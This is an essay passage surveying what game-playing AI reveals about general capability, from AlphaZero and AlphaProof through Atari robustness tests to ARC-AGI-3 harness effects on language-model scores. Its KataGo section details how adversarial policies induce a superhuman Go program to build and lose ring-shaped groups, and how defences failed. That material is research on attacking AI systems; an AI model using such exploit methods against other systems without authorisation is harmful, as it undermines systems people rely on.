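In some fields, people can recreate the conditions that the method needs. Multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, is a basic step in much of computing, and the usual procedure for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Such shortcuts correspond to ways of splitting a particular three-dimensional array of numbers into simple pieces, with one multiplication for each piece. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for these splits into a single-player game. Their program AlphaTensor, which builds on AlphaZero, found procedures that use fewer multiplications than the best known ones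 for many sizes of matrix.

The problem suited AlphaZero's method very well. A computer can check a solution by adding the pieces back together and score it by counting them. Each move needs only arithmetic, so the program can play as many games as its hardware allows.

Proofs are harder to score, because a proof in ordinary language needs an expert to judge it. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Their system, AlphaProof, is inspired by AlphaZero and learns by trying to prove statements in Lean. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the team used automatic translation to produce 80 million formal statements for training.

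Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The score was equivalent to a silver medal. The programs took several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), whereas human contestants have nine hours.

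Julian Schrittwieser, one of AlphaZero's designers, suggested in Scientific American in 2018 that the algorithm might one day help a mathematician find a proof. AlphaProof supports his suggestion and is good evidence that the method extends well beyond board games. But each extension still required a team of researchers to find a way to score the new task, and each produced another narrow system. AlphaTensor cannot prove theorems, and AlphaProof needed a separate system for geometry.

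### The 2017 dispute over AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero revived an old argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. They had debated whether a single AI system might improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson thought this unlikely because he believed broad ability depends on a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialized tools, which no single project could assemble quickly.

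In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero counted against the view that AI capability depends on slowly accumulated expertise. DeepMind had discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and produced a stronger player. The program was also simpler than its predecessors, and it came from one laboratory. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to being far beyond them. Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but he argued that progress should not look like this, even in a narrow field, if the view were correct.

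Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks. Sorting algorithms put lists in order far faster than anyone can, and linear regression often predicts better than human judgment. AlphaGo Zero added another tool. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, so finding one more is little evidence of how many a broadly capable system would need.

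On the evidence available in 2017, Hanson had the stronger argument. Everything people know about Go strategy follows from the rules, so a program with the rules and enough computing power can rediscover it. Most facts about medicine or law do not follow from any rules a programmer could supply. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and pointed out that people had taken centuries to learn Go even though they had the rules too. This comparison shows how fast a machine can learn once it has all the information it needs, but not how it would get that information in other fields.

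Later developments fit Yudkowsky's view better. Large language models perform a wide range of tasks with a fairly simple design and no separate tool for each. Hanson had estimated from past rates of progress that human-level AI might take centuries, which now looks far too long. But language models gained their breadth by learning from vast amounts of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that Hanson considered important and AlphaGo Zero did without. Several companies have also built models of similar breadth, so no single laboratory has pulled far ahead of the others as Yudkowsky feared.

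### Built-in structure and computing power

Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputed this. He wrote cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. On a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to it. AlphaGo Zero began with a tree search, the rules of Go and a type of network that recognizes a pattern wherever it appears on the board. DeepMind's earlier Atari program had much less built in, and Marcus suspected that it would have failed at Go.

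He was right that search was important. When Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search, its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below that of the first published AlphaGo.

Marcus also predicted that a method for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either had needed alone. MuZero provided a test 22 months later, and the results were mixed. It added a learned model but had less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero. Its developers also still adjusted it to each type of game. It explored 800 lines per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and its input included the last 8 positions in Go and the last 100 in chess. In Atari it played well even when it explored only one line per move, which fits Marcus's view that search contributes little there.

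Sutton (2019) drew the opposite conclusion from the same history in *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had all tried to build human knowledge into their systems. Sutton argued that this helped at first but later held them back, and that the breakthroughs came from general methods that could use ever more computing power. He considered search and learning the two most important of these methods.

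Sutton and Marcus both credit AlphaZero's success partly to tree search, which Marcus counts as built-in structure and Sutton as a general method. They disagree mainly about what else to build in. Marcus wants AI systems to start with ways of representing objects, places and causes, while Sutton lists space, objects and symmetries among the things designers should leave out.

AlphaZero's results support Sutton's view on symmetries. AlphaGo Zero used them to get eight times as many training examples, but AlphaZero did not, and it still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. Language models also support Sutton's view, because they became fluent without the built-in operations on the tree structure of sentences that Marcus thought understanding language would probably require. Marcus has a stronger case on efficiency, since language models are trained on far more text than any child hears.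 Built-in structure might well reduce the amount of experience they need, even if enough experience can replace it.

### What a forecaster should have concluded

Forecasters had to interpret AlphaGo before most of this had happened. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published just before the match with Lee Sedol in March 2016, Brundage argued that forecasters should account for the program's hardware, data and effort before judging how surprising it was. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, more than any earlier Go program on record. The smallest, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, was only slightly better than its best rivals. Hardware alone raised the rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, and a player with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 99%.

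Expert opinion about Go varied more than the news coverage suggested. Plaat recalls that specialists expected grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away, and Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, also thought it would take about a decade. Michael Bowling, a leading researcher on poker programs, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. Hiroshi Yamashita had come closer still in 2011 by simply extending the trend in the strength of Go programs. The extended line reached the top human level in 2015, a year before AlphaGo beat Lee.

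Brundage made a similar projection from AlphaGo's hardware tests. He concluded that more computing power and thinking time might be enough to reach Lee's level, and he gave the program a very good chance of winning. Both extrapolations were more accurate than the forecasts of experts who relied on intuition, although one success proves little.

Forecasters should also look beyond the average, as the Atari results illustrate. By Brundage's account, programs roughly matched people only around 2014 and 2015. By early 2016 their median score was well above the human score and their mean was about six times as high, but they still trailed people on a few games. Programs did not surpass the human score on every game until Agent57, four years later. Someone who extrapolated the average would have expected this much sooner.

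Brundage also said in advance that people, himself included, should consider AI techniques more general if self-play alone proved sufficient or if similar networks succeeded at other games. AlphaGo Zero met the first condition 19 months later, and AlphaZero met the second soon afterwards. A forecaster at the end of 2017 should therefore have expected rapid progress wherever someone could supply a clear score and a simulator that needed little compute. The 2019 results for poker and StarCraft II fit that expectation, as does AlphaProof.

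Observers should have been much less confident about broad systems. Brundage described the progress up to 2016 as "general approaches for building narrow systems" and warned that it did not imply much progress towards general systems. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used more general training methods, but the resulting systems were no broader.

The broad systems that arrived in the 2020s came mainly from language modelling. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a vast collection of human writing, which covers so many subjects that a single model can do many kinds of task. They then use reinforcement learning, which has been especially useful in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Someone who saw AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and predicted broadly capable AI within a decade would have been roughly right about the date but probably wrong about the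 method, since most of the breadth came from human writing rather than self-play.

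## What happens when the game or the opponent changes

A network trained for chess cannot play Go, but many changes are much smaller than switching games. Robustness is the extent to which a skill survives small changes in the task or the opponent. A chess player who does just as well with red and blue pieces is robust to that change. Transfer is when a skill carries over to a different task, which is the effect that the studies of chess lessons tested for.

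General capability includes competence at tasks that nobody trained the system to do, and a familiar game with one detail altered is about the easiest task of that kind. A generally capable system should also be able to apply what it has learned to new tasks. A system that fails on an altered game that people find easy probably lacks general capability. Success is weaker evidence that a system has it, because engineers can train a narrow system on many versions of one game.

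### Atari games with small changes

Researchers usually test Atari agents on the same game the agents trained on, so the scores are weak evidence of robustness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) cites two groups that altered the games in 2018. Zhang and colleagues abruptly changed the backgrounds. Farebrother and colleagues tested DQN, the type of agent DeepMind introduced in 2015, on more complex versions of its training games. It did badly, though people would probably also score lower on a harder game.

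Blüml and colleagues therefore made most of their altered games easier. They overwrote values in the console's memory to stop the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, and to remove the deadly monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, and earlier work had found that agents learn to locate the ball by looking at that paddle. In the altered version, the computer's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent, which makes the game no harder for a person watching the ball.

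The researchers recruited about 130 adults online, without selecting for skill at games, to check that people could cope with the changes. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. The agents had trained for the equivalent of about 39 days.

People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly on Bank Heist, and fell more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. The agents' scores fell sharply on most games. Even IMPALA, which declined least among the standard agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. Yet IMPALA's average score across a wider set of about 30 altered games stayed above the human reference score, so an agent can lose much of its skill and still look superhuman by the usual measure.

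The comparison favours people in two ways. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 games partly because most agents did worse on the altered versions, so the results show that such failures exist but not how common they are. People also kept learning during the test, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. This second difference is a weaker objection to the comparison, since learning during a task is part of what makes people's abilities general.

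Some agents in the study received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. The best of these lost less than 30% of their score on 9 of the 15 games, and colour changes hardly affected them. This partly supports Marcus's case for built-in structure. But most changes to how a game works still caused large drops in score. *JAXtari* (2026), a faster rebuild of the Atari test environment, includes similar modifications, which should make these checks more routine.

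General capability makes a system more likely to be robust, but broadly capable systems can also be sensitive to small changes. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) had language models play the survival game Craftax with the same information displayed in different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward when it saw the map as a grid of text symbols, 3.7% when it saw pictures, and 0.3% when it read the game's original text descriptions. Each score is an average of only five games, and a person might also struggle to play from the written coordinates in the text descriptions.

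### How a weak player beats KataGo

A new opponent can expose a weakness even if the rules and the board stay the same. KataGo, which learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) studied it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

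The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. It could query KataGo's network for the likely reply to any position but had no access to the network's weights. AlphaZero's search models the opponent as choosing moves the way the program does. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, which helped it find plans that work against KataGo but perhaps not against other opponents.

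A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers blocked this near-technicality by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and then trained a new adversary.

The second adversary exploits a more serious flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. With KataGo searching 4,096 lines of play per move, enough to be much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million lines, which takes over an hour per move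 on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. Yet by the Elo formula, its 97.3% score against KataGo implies a lead of about 620 points, which would also rank it above every human. The formula fails here because it assumes that one number per player can predict every result.

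People can use the trick as well. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned it from the adversary's game records. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs, so the flaw is not unique to KataGo.

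A program can therefore be superhuman on average and still make gross errors in rare positions, because an average weights each position by how often it comes up. Suppose a fatal ring arises in one ordinary game in 10,000. Correcting the flaw would raise the program's win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little to show up in a rating. But a hostile opponent can make the ring more common, and one who can bring it about in 97% of games will win at least 97% of them.

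### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | Attack | Lines searched per move by the defender | Games won by the attacker |
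|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 version) | Induces KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same (May 2024 version) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | New attacker, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different type of neural network | A ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

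The defences did help, since the separately trained attacker in the table won very few games once the program searched further. Each defended program also learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, but then lost to attacks using rings that people find only subtly different and about equally easy to handle.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of network, which builds up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might not follow a long ring. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and it had the same weakness. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program trained only against copies of itself may rarely see positions that those copies never play towards. Training against a more varied population, as AlphaStar did, might help,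 but they did not test it.

### Whether human blind spots are any different

The mere existence of a blind spot is poor evidence that a system is narrow, because people have blind spots too. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, and strong chess players sometimes fall into opening traps. The adversary could also practise against a fixed copy of the system until something worked, which nobody can do against a grandmaster. If someone could, they might well find a silly way to beat a human champion.

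How the player responds to the loss is more informative. Someone who loses a ring-shaped group can work out what went wrong, or ask a friend to explain it, and then watch for rings of other shapes and sizes. Tseng and colleagues observe that it is easy to tell novices how to defend against the attack, but KataGo trained on many examples of it and still lost to new variants. The kind of error also matters, because a trap that catches a champion usually catches weaker players too, while KataGo loses ring-shaped groups in positions that an amateur would handle correctly.

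A fair test would give a person and a program the same few losses to one trick to learn from, then count how often each loses to new variants of it. If people kept losing as KataGo does, its failures would no longer be a reason to think it is less general than people.

### Language models that improve after playing games

All the game specialists above learned only their games, but training on games affects language models differently. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained several small models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny form of poker) and a simple negotiation game, then tested them on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics.

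One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. The game returns a result R of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then makes the text each side wrote more or less likely in proportion to

A = R − b,

where b is the recent average result for that side of that game. If the first player averages +0.2 at tic-tac-toe, a win as first player counts as +0.8 and a loss as −1.2. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out any reasoning.

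The table gives average scores on the eight tests. The first three models listed are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions.

| Model | Before | After imitating 25,000 expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
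| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Playing against an opponent that moved at random did not help, and playing against a fixed language model helped less than self-play. The improvement therefore depends on what happens in the games and not just on extra training.

But the gains were 8 to 10.5 points for the base models and only 1 to 2 for the two models that already had further training. Part of the larger gains probably came from learning to use abilities the models already had. Before training, the base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player making random legal moves won 24.5%. The model probably did worse than chance because it often failed to give a legal move in the required format, and similar problems may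 have lowered its mathematics scores.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, worked with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts pictures as well as text. They trained it on a two-player version of Snake and on a task that involves judging how far an object has turned. Training on both raised its average from 47.7 to 50.6 on three mathematics tests, slightly above the 50.1 of a similar model trained on mathematics itself. Its general visual ability hardly changed. The controls for Snake alone are more revealing:

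| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | Arithmetic about pictured blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Snake, with reasoning hints | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
| Snake, without hints | 48.0 | 50.1 | 80.4 |
| Snake, rewards for matching random moves | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| Imitation on the same Snake data | 38.0 | 32.1 | 71.5 |

Meaningless rewards produced almost no improvement, so the model must have learned something from playing well. However, most of the improvement was on questions about pictured blocks. GPT-4o wrote the hints, such as finding the nearest apple by adding horizontal and vertical distances. Without these hints, the gain in mathematics was only 0.3 points.

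### Later experiments

By 2026 other groups had obtained similar improvements but also given reasons to doubt that games are special. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, had a larger model play SPIRAL's three games against itself and trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate it. The small model's average on 13 tests rose from 45.5 to 60.6. Imitating the same larger model on an equal amount of reasoning unrelated to games raised the average to 60.8. Most studies of chess lessons lacked this kind of comparison, and here too the advantage of games disappeared once it was made.

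Training on more games did help. Imitation on 29 families of games, most of them written by a language model, brought the average to 62.5, and self-play then raised it to 64.9. That 2.4-point gain is close to what SPIRAL achieved with models that had already received further training. Self-play on games probably adds a couple of points once a model has learned to reason in writing.

Two other results are more favourable to training on games and puzzles. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks. The model then solved 63.5% of the problems in Reasoning Gym, a test made up of automatically generated puzzles, and outscored versions trained on mathematics or code. These puzzles are probably closer to games than most school or office work is. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that a model improved at hard mathematics after further training on logic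 puzzles alone.

The training method seems to matter at least as much as the material. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a model that imitated correct proofs learned the task without improving elsewhere, and rewards unrelated to correctness did not help either. Those tasks were not games, but the results match Xie and colleagues' controls. In GameSmith, however, imitation produced most of the gain, so the conditions for transfer remain unclear. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the extent of transfer from reinforcement learning as "actively debated".

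### Why a game engine gains nothing similar

A language model is trained on a great deal of mathematics before it plays its first game, and it uses the same network and the same written language for both. If training on poker makes it more likely to write "Case 1: fold" and "Case 2: call" and compare the two, it may also divide algebra problems into cases more often. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to identify such habits and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of late game records and 71% of mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values, which is more specific to gambling, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures depend on GPT-4.1's judgment, and similar frequencies do not prove that training on games caused the habit in mathematics, but that explanation is plausible.

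AlphaZero's network cannot take an algebra problem as input, and it has no knowledge of algebra that a better habit could draw on. The transfer in language models therefore shows that games can improve a system that is already broad, not that mastering a game makes a system broad.

The language models did not master their games. After training on all three, SPIRAL's model won 54.3% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash at tic-tac-toe, a game that a perfect player never loses. It still improved at mathematics, whereas KataGo became superhuman at Go without learning any mathematics. Better evidence that mastering a game produces broader ability would be a network that learned a game without any human text and then learned arithmetic faster than an untrained copy.

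## Learning games never seen before as a test of generality

Researchers can go further than altering a familiar game by giving a system one it has never seen. Nobody can have built a narrow system for that game in advance, so a win is much better evidence of general capability than a win at chess. To do well, the system must also learn the game quickly, and some researchers consider this ability to learn the core of intelligence.

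### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made the best-known case for this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished a system's skill at a task from how efficiently it learns new skills. He argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. Someone who reached AlphaGo Zero's strength after 10,000 games, rather than the program's 4.9 million, would be equally skilled but would have needed about a five-hundredth of the practice.

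Chollet turned this idea into a formula. Without its weights and its averaging over different courses of training, it amounts to

Intelligence = average over tasks of [generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)].

Generalization difficulty is how much a task differs from what the system has already encountered. Prior knowledge is the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the information it takes in while learning. A system therefore scores highly if it masters unfamiliar tasks with little prior knowledge or experience. The score also depends on which tasks are averaged, and Chollet recommended using the range of tasks that people can do.

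### A sum over every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier tried to avoid choosing a range by including every task that a computer could simulate. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined the intelligence Υ of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

E is the set of all computable environments, which are the worlds or games that some program could generate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth, so simple environments count for much more.

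The formula rewards breadth, because an agent cannot gain more from a game than that game's weight. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect chess would add only about 10^(−301) to the total, and Deep Blue would score almost nothing. But any other activity as complicated as chess would also add almost nothing, and environments simpler than any game people enjoy would determine nearly the whole total.

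Nobody can calculate Υ, mainly because nobody can calculate K. The infinite number of environments would still allow a good approximation, because the weights shrink so quickly. But proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those may run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. Chollet's formula has the same problem, since it also uses the lengths of shortest programs to measure knowledge and difficulty. In practice, researchers choose a manageable set of new games and measure how well a system plays them.

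### From contests to generated games

The General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005, was an early attempt at such a test. Entrants submit a program without knowing the games. Shortly before each match, the program receives the complete rules in a formal language and must then play without human help. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won three times by playing out many games from the current position and favouring the moves that tended to win. It could play a far wider range of games than Deep Blue, but only if the rules were written in that formal language rather than in English.

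Language models can write such rulebooks as well as read them. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's model o1 write rules and code for 1,000 two-player games, at a cost of $1,162. They removed games that crashed, never ended or needed too much computing power. To make sure that skill mattered, they kept only games in which one trained player could clearly beat another. The remaining 126 games form a benchmark called gg-bench.

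For each game, a small network learns by self-play, and the language model plays 30 games against it. The language model gets the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models that answer without reasoning first won between 7% and 10% of their games. Reasoning models won between 31% and 36%, and o1 had the highest win rate. The opponents were beatable, since stronger networks won 91% of games against them on average. But Verma and colleagues give no human win rate in these results, so 36% could be better or worse than a person would manage after reading the same rules.

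Generated games may also be less new than they look. In one of them, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, never next to a claimed square, until someone cannot move. This is a version of Dawson's chess, which mathematicians solved in the 1950s. The filtering narrowed the selection too, raising the share of games about numbers from 20% to 37% and cutting that of combat games from 31% to 9%, probably because combat rules are harder to turn into working code.

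### AI GameStore

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, propose testing systems on games that people designed for other people. They object to weightings like Legg and Hutter's because these put most of the weight on games that nobody would build or enjoy. Their ideal test would sample from all the games people could invent, in proportion to how likely people are to create and spread them. They argue that games are small-scale versions of real activities, that people design them partly to prepare for life, and that together they use nearly every human skill. If they are right, a system that could learn any such game as well as a person would have the abilities it needs in the human world.

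The argument is plausible for all conceivable games, including long negotiations and realistic simulations of work. It is weaker for the games in an app store. Designers make many of these games to hold players' attention for a few minutes and sell advertising. A game also needs a score, which much ordinary work lacks.

For a first version, Ying and colleagues started with about 7,500 entries from Apple's top charts in 15 countries, along with popular independent games from the Steam store. They kept well-reviewed games that a person can play within a few minutes without much specialist knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote simplified versions of 100 of them, and the researchers played each one and asked for corrections, which took about half an hour per game.

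The researchers recruited 106 people online. Each person played ten of the games for two minutes per game, so every game had about 11 human players. Seven models played all 100 games three times. Because the models are slow, the game paused every second while the model chose its key presses for the next second. The model's input was a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes.

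| Model | Score (human median = 100) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.3 | 5.9–11.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.7 | 5.5–10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 5.4–10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1 | 5.1–9.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.1 | 4.4–8.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.9 | 4.3–7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.7 | 3.4–6.4 |

The best model scores slightly higher in the paper's main chart, at 8.5% of the human median. Including the pauses, models usually needed at least 20 minutes for two minutes of play.

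These figures are geometric means, calculated by multiplying the 100 scores together and taking the hundredth root. This stops a few very high scores from dominating, but makes failures count heavily. Models scored below 1% of the human median on 30–40% of the games and usually between 10% and 30% on the others. Ying and colleagues count anything below 1% as 1%. A model with 20% on 65 games and 0% on the other 35 would therefore have a mean of about 7%. If the minimum were 0.1%, its mean would be about 3%. The gap between models and people is clearly large, but its size depends on the minimum chosen.

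Slow reactions explain little of the models' poor performance, because they did about as badly on puzzles and other games that need no precise timing. Some of the failures happened because the models did not learn as they played. In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto another, which the rules forbid. People made the same mistake at first but soon stopped.

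The paper identifies memory, planning and working out hidden rules as the models' main weaknesses, but planning is the main demand in only four of the games, discovering rules in three, and memory in none. Since players also get a description of each game, the test mostly measures how well they play a simple game after a short explanation. Two minutes leave little time for learning, and the human players may have had years of practice with similar apps.

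Still, the scores seem to measure something broader than skill at particular games. The models' ranking correlated at 0.94 with their ranking on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many other tests. The corresponding figure for chess and poker was about 0.16 in the Game Arena matches. A set of 100 different games should track general capability better than any single game, although seven models are too few to establish how much better.

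In the paper's most recent result, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.5% on the ten public games while running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Opus 4.5 scored 5.9% in the usual harness. The two runs differed in both model and harness, and with only ten games, the interval around the lower score runs from 2.1% to 16.9%. The best models have since improved greatly on another test made of new games, so 8.5% probably understates what they could now do.

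### The design of ARC-AGI-3

That other test is ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, of which 25 are public demonstrations and 110 are kept private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and require only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

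The designers also checked that the games differ. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. This is a practical application of the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game had at least two solvers, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game records that the average human tester scored 48%.

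The score measures how few actions a player needs. For each level it is

S = (h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the number taken by the middle-ranked person among those who finished. A cap stops unusually short solutions from adding much. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth 5/15. A system that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. One that matches the person on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A low score can therefore come from slow play as well as failure.

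The foundation lowered the human standard soon after the launch in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the original standard was the performance of the second-best of ten players, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro led under it with 0.37%. Under the revised scoring, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. A system that solved only the first level of each five-level game, at the human pace, would have scored 6.7%, so even the best model had failed almost completely.

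### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

| Date (2026) | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Private | Standard | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Private | Standard | 30.16% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Private | Standard | 62.7% |
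| September | GPT-6 Astra | Private | OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The record score of 30.16% comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Days later, OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score and found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest moves once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material, the model's score on the public games nearly tripled. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 had played the private games, which are harder.

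The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves hidden reasoning and summarizes long histories, using features OpenAI designed for its own models. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in this harness, well above its best standard score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores come from different harnesses.

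Astra's 99.9% score is the better guide to what it can do in normal use, since a person who forgot all their reasoning after each move would also play badly. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings open to every customer but rejects any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

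Harnesses of the kind he rejects can produce high scores that are weak evidence of general ability. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a purpose-built system, Tycho, with a self-reported 100% on the public games. ARC Prize's own demonstration program gets the same score by replaying human moves.

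The paper *ARC-AGI-3* also takes the Duke result as evidence that models can see the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), subtitled "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3", disagrees. The Duke result does not settle the question, because the harness let the model run code on past frames, and the model may have relied on that code for some of its perception.

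### What a near-perfect score shows

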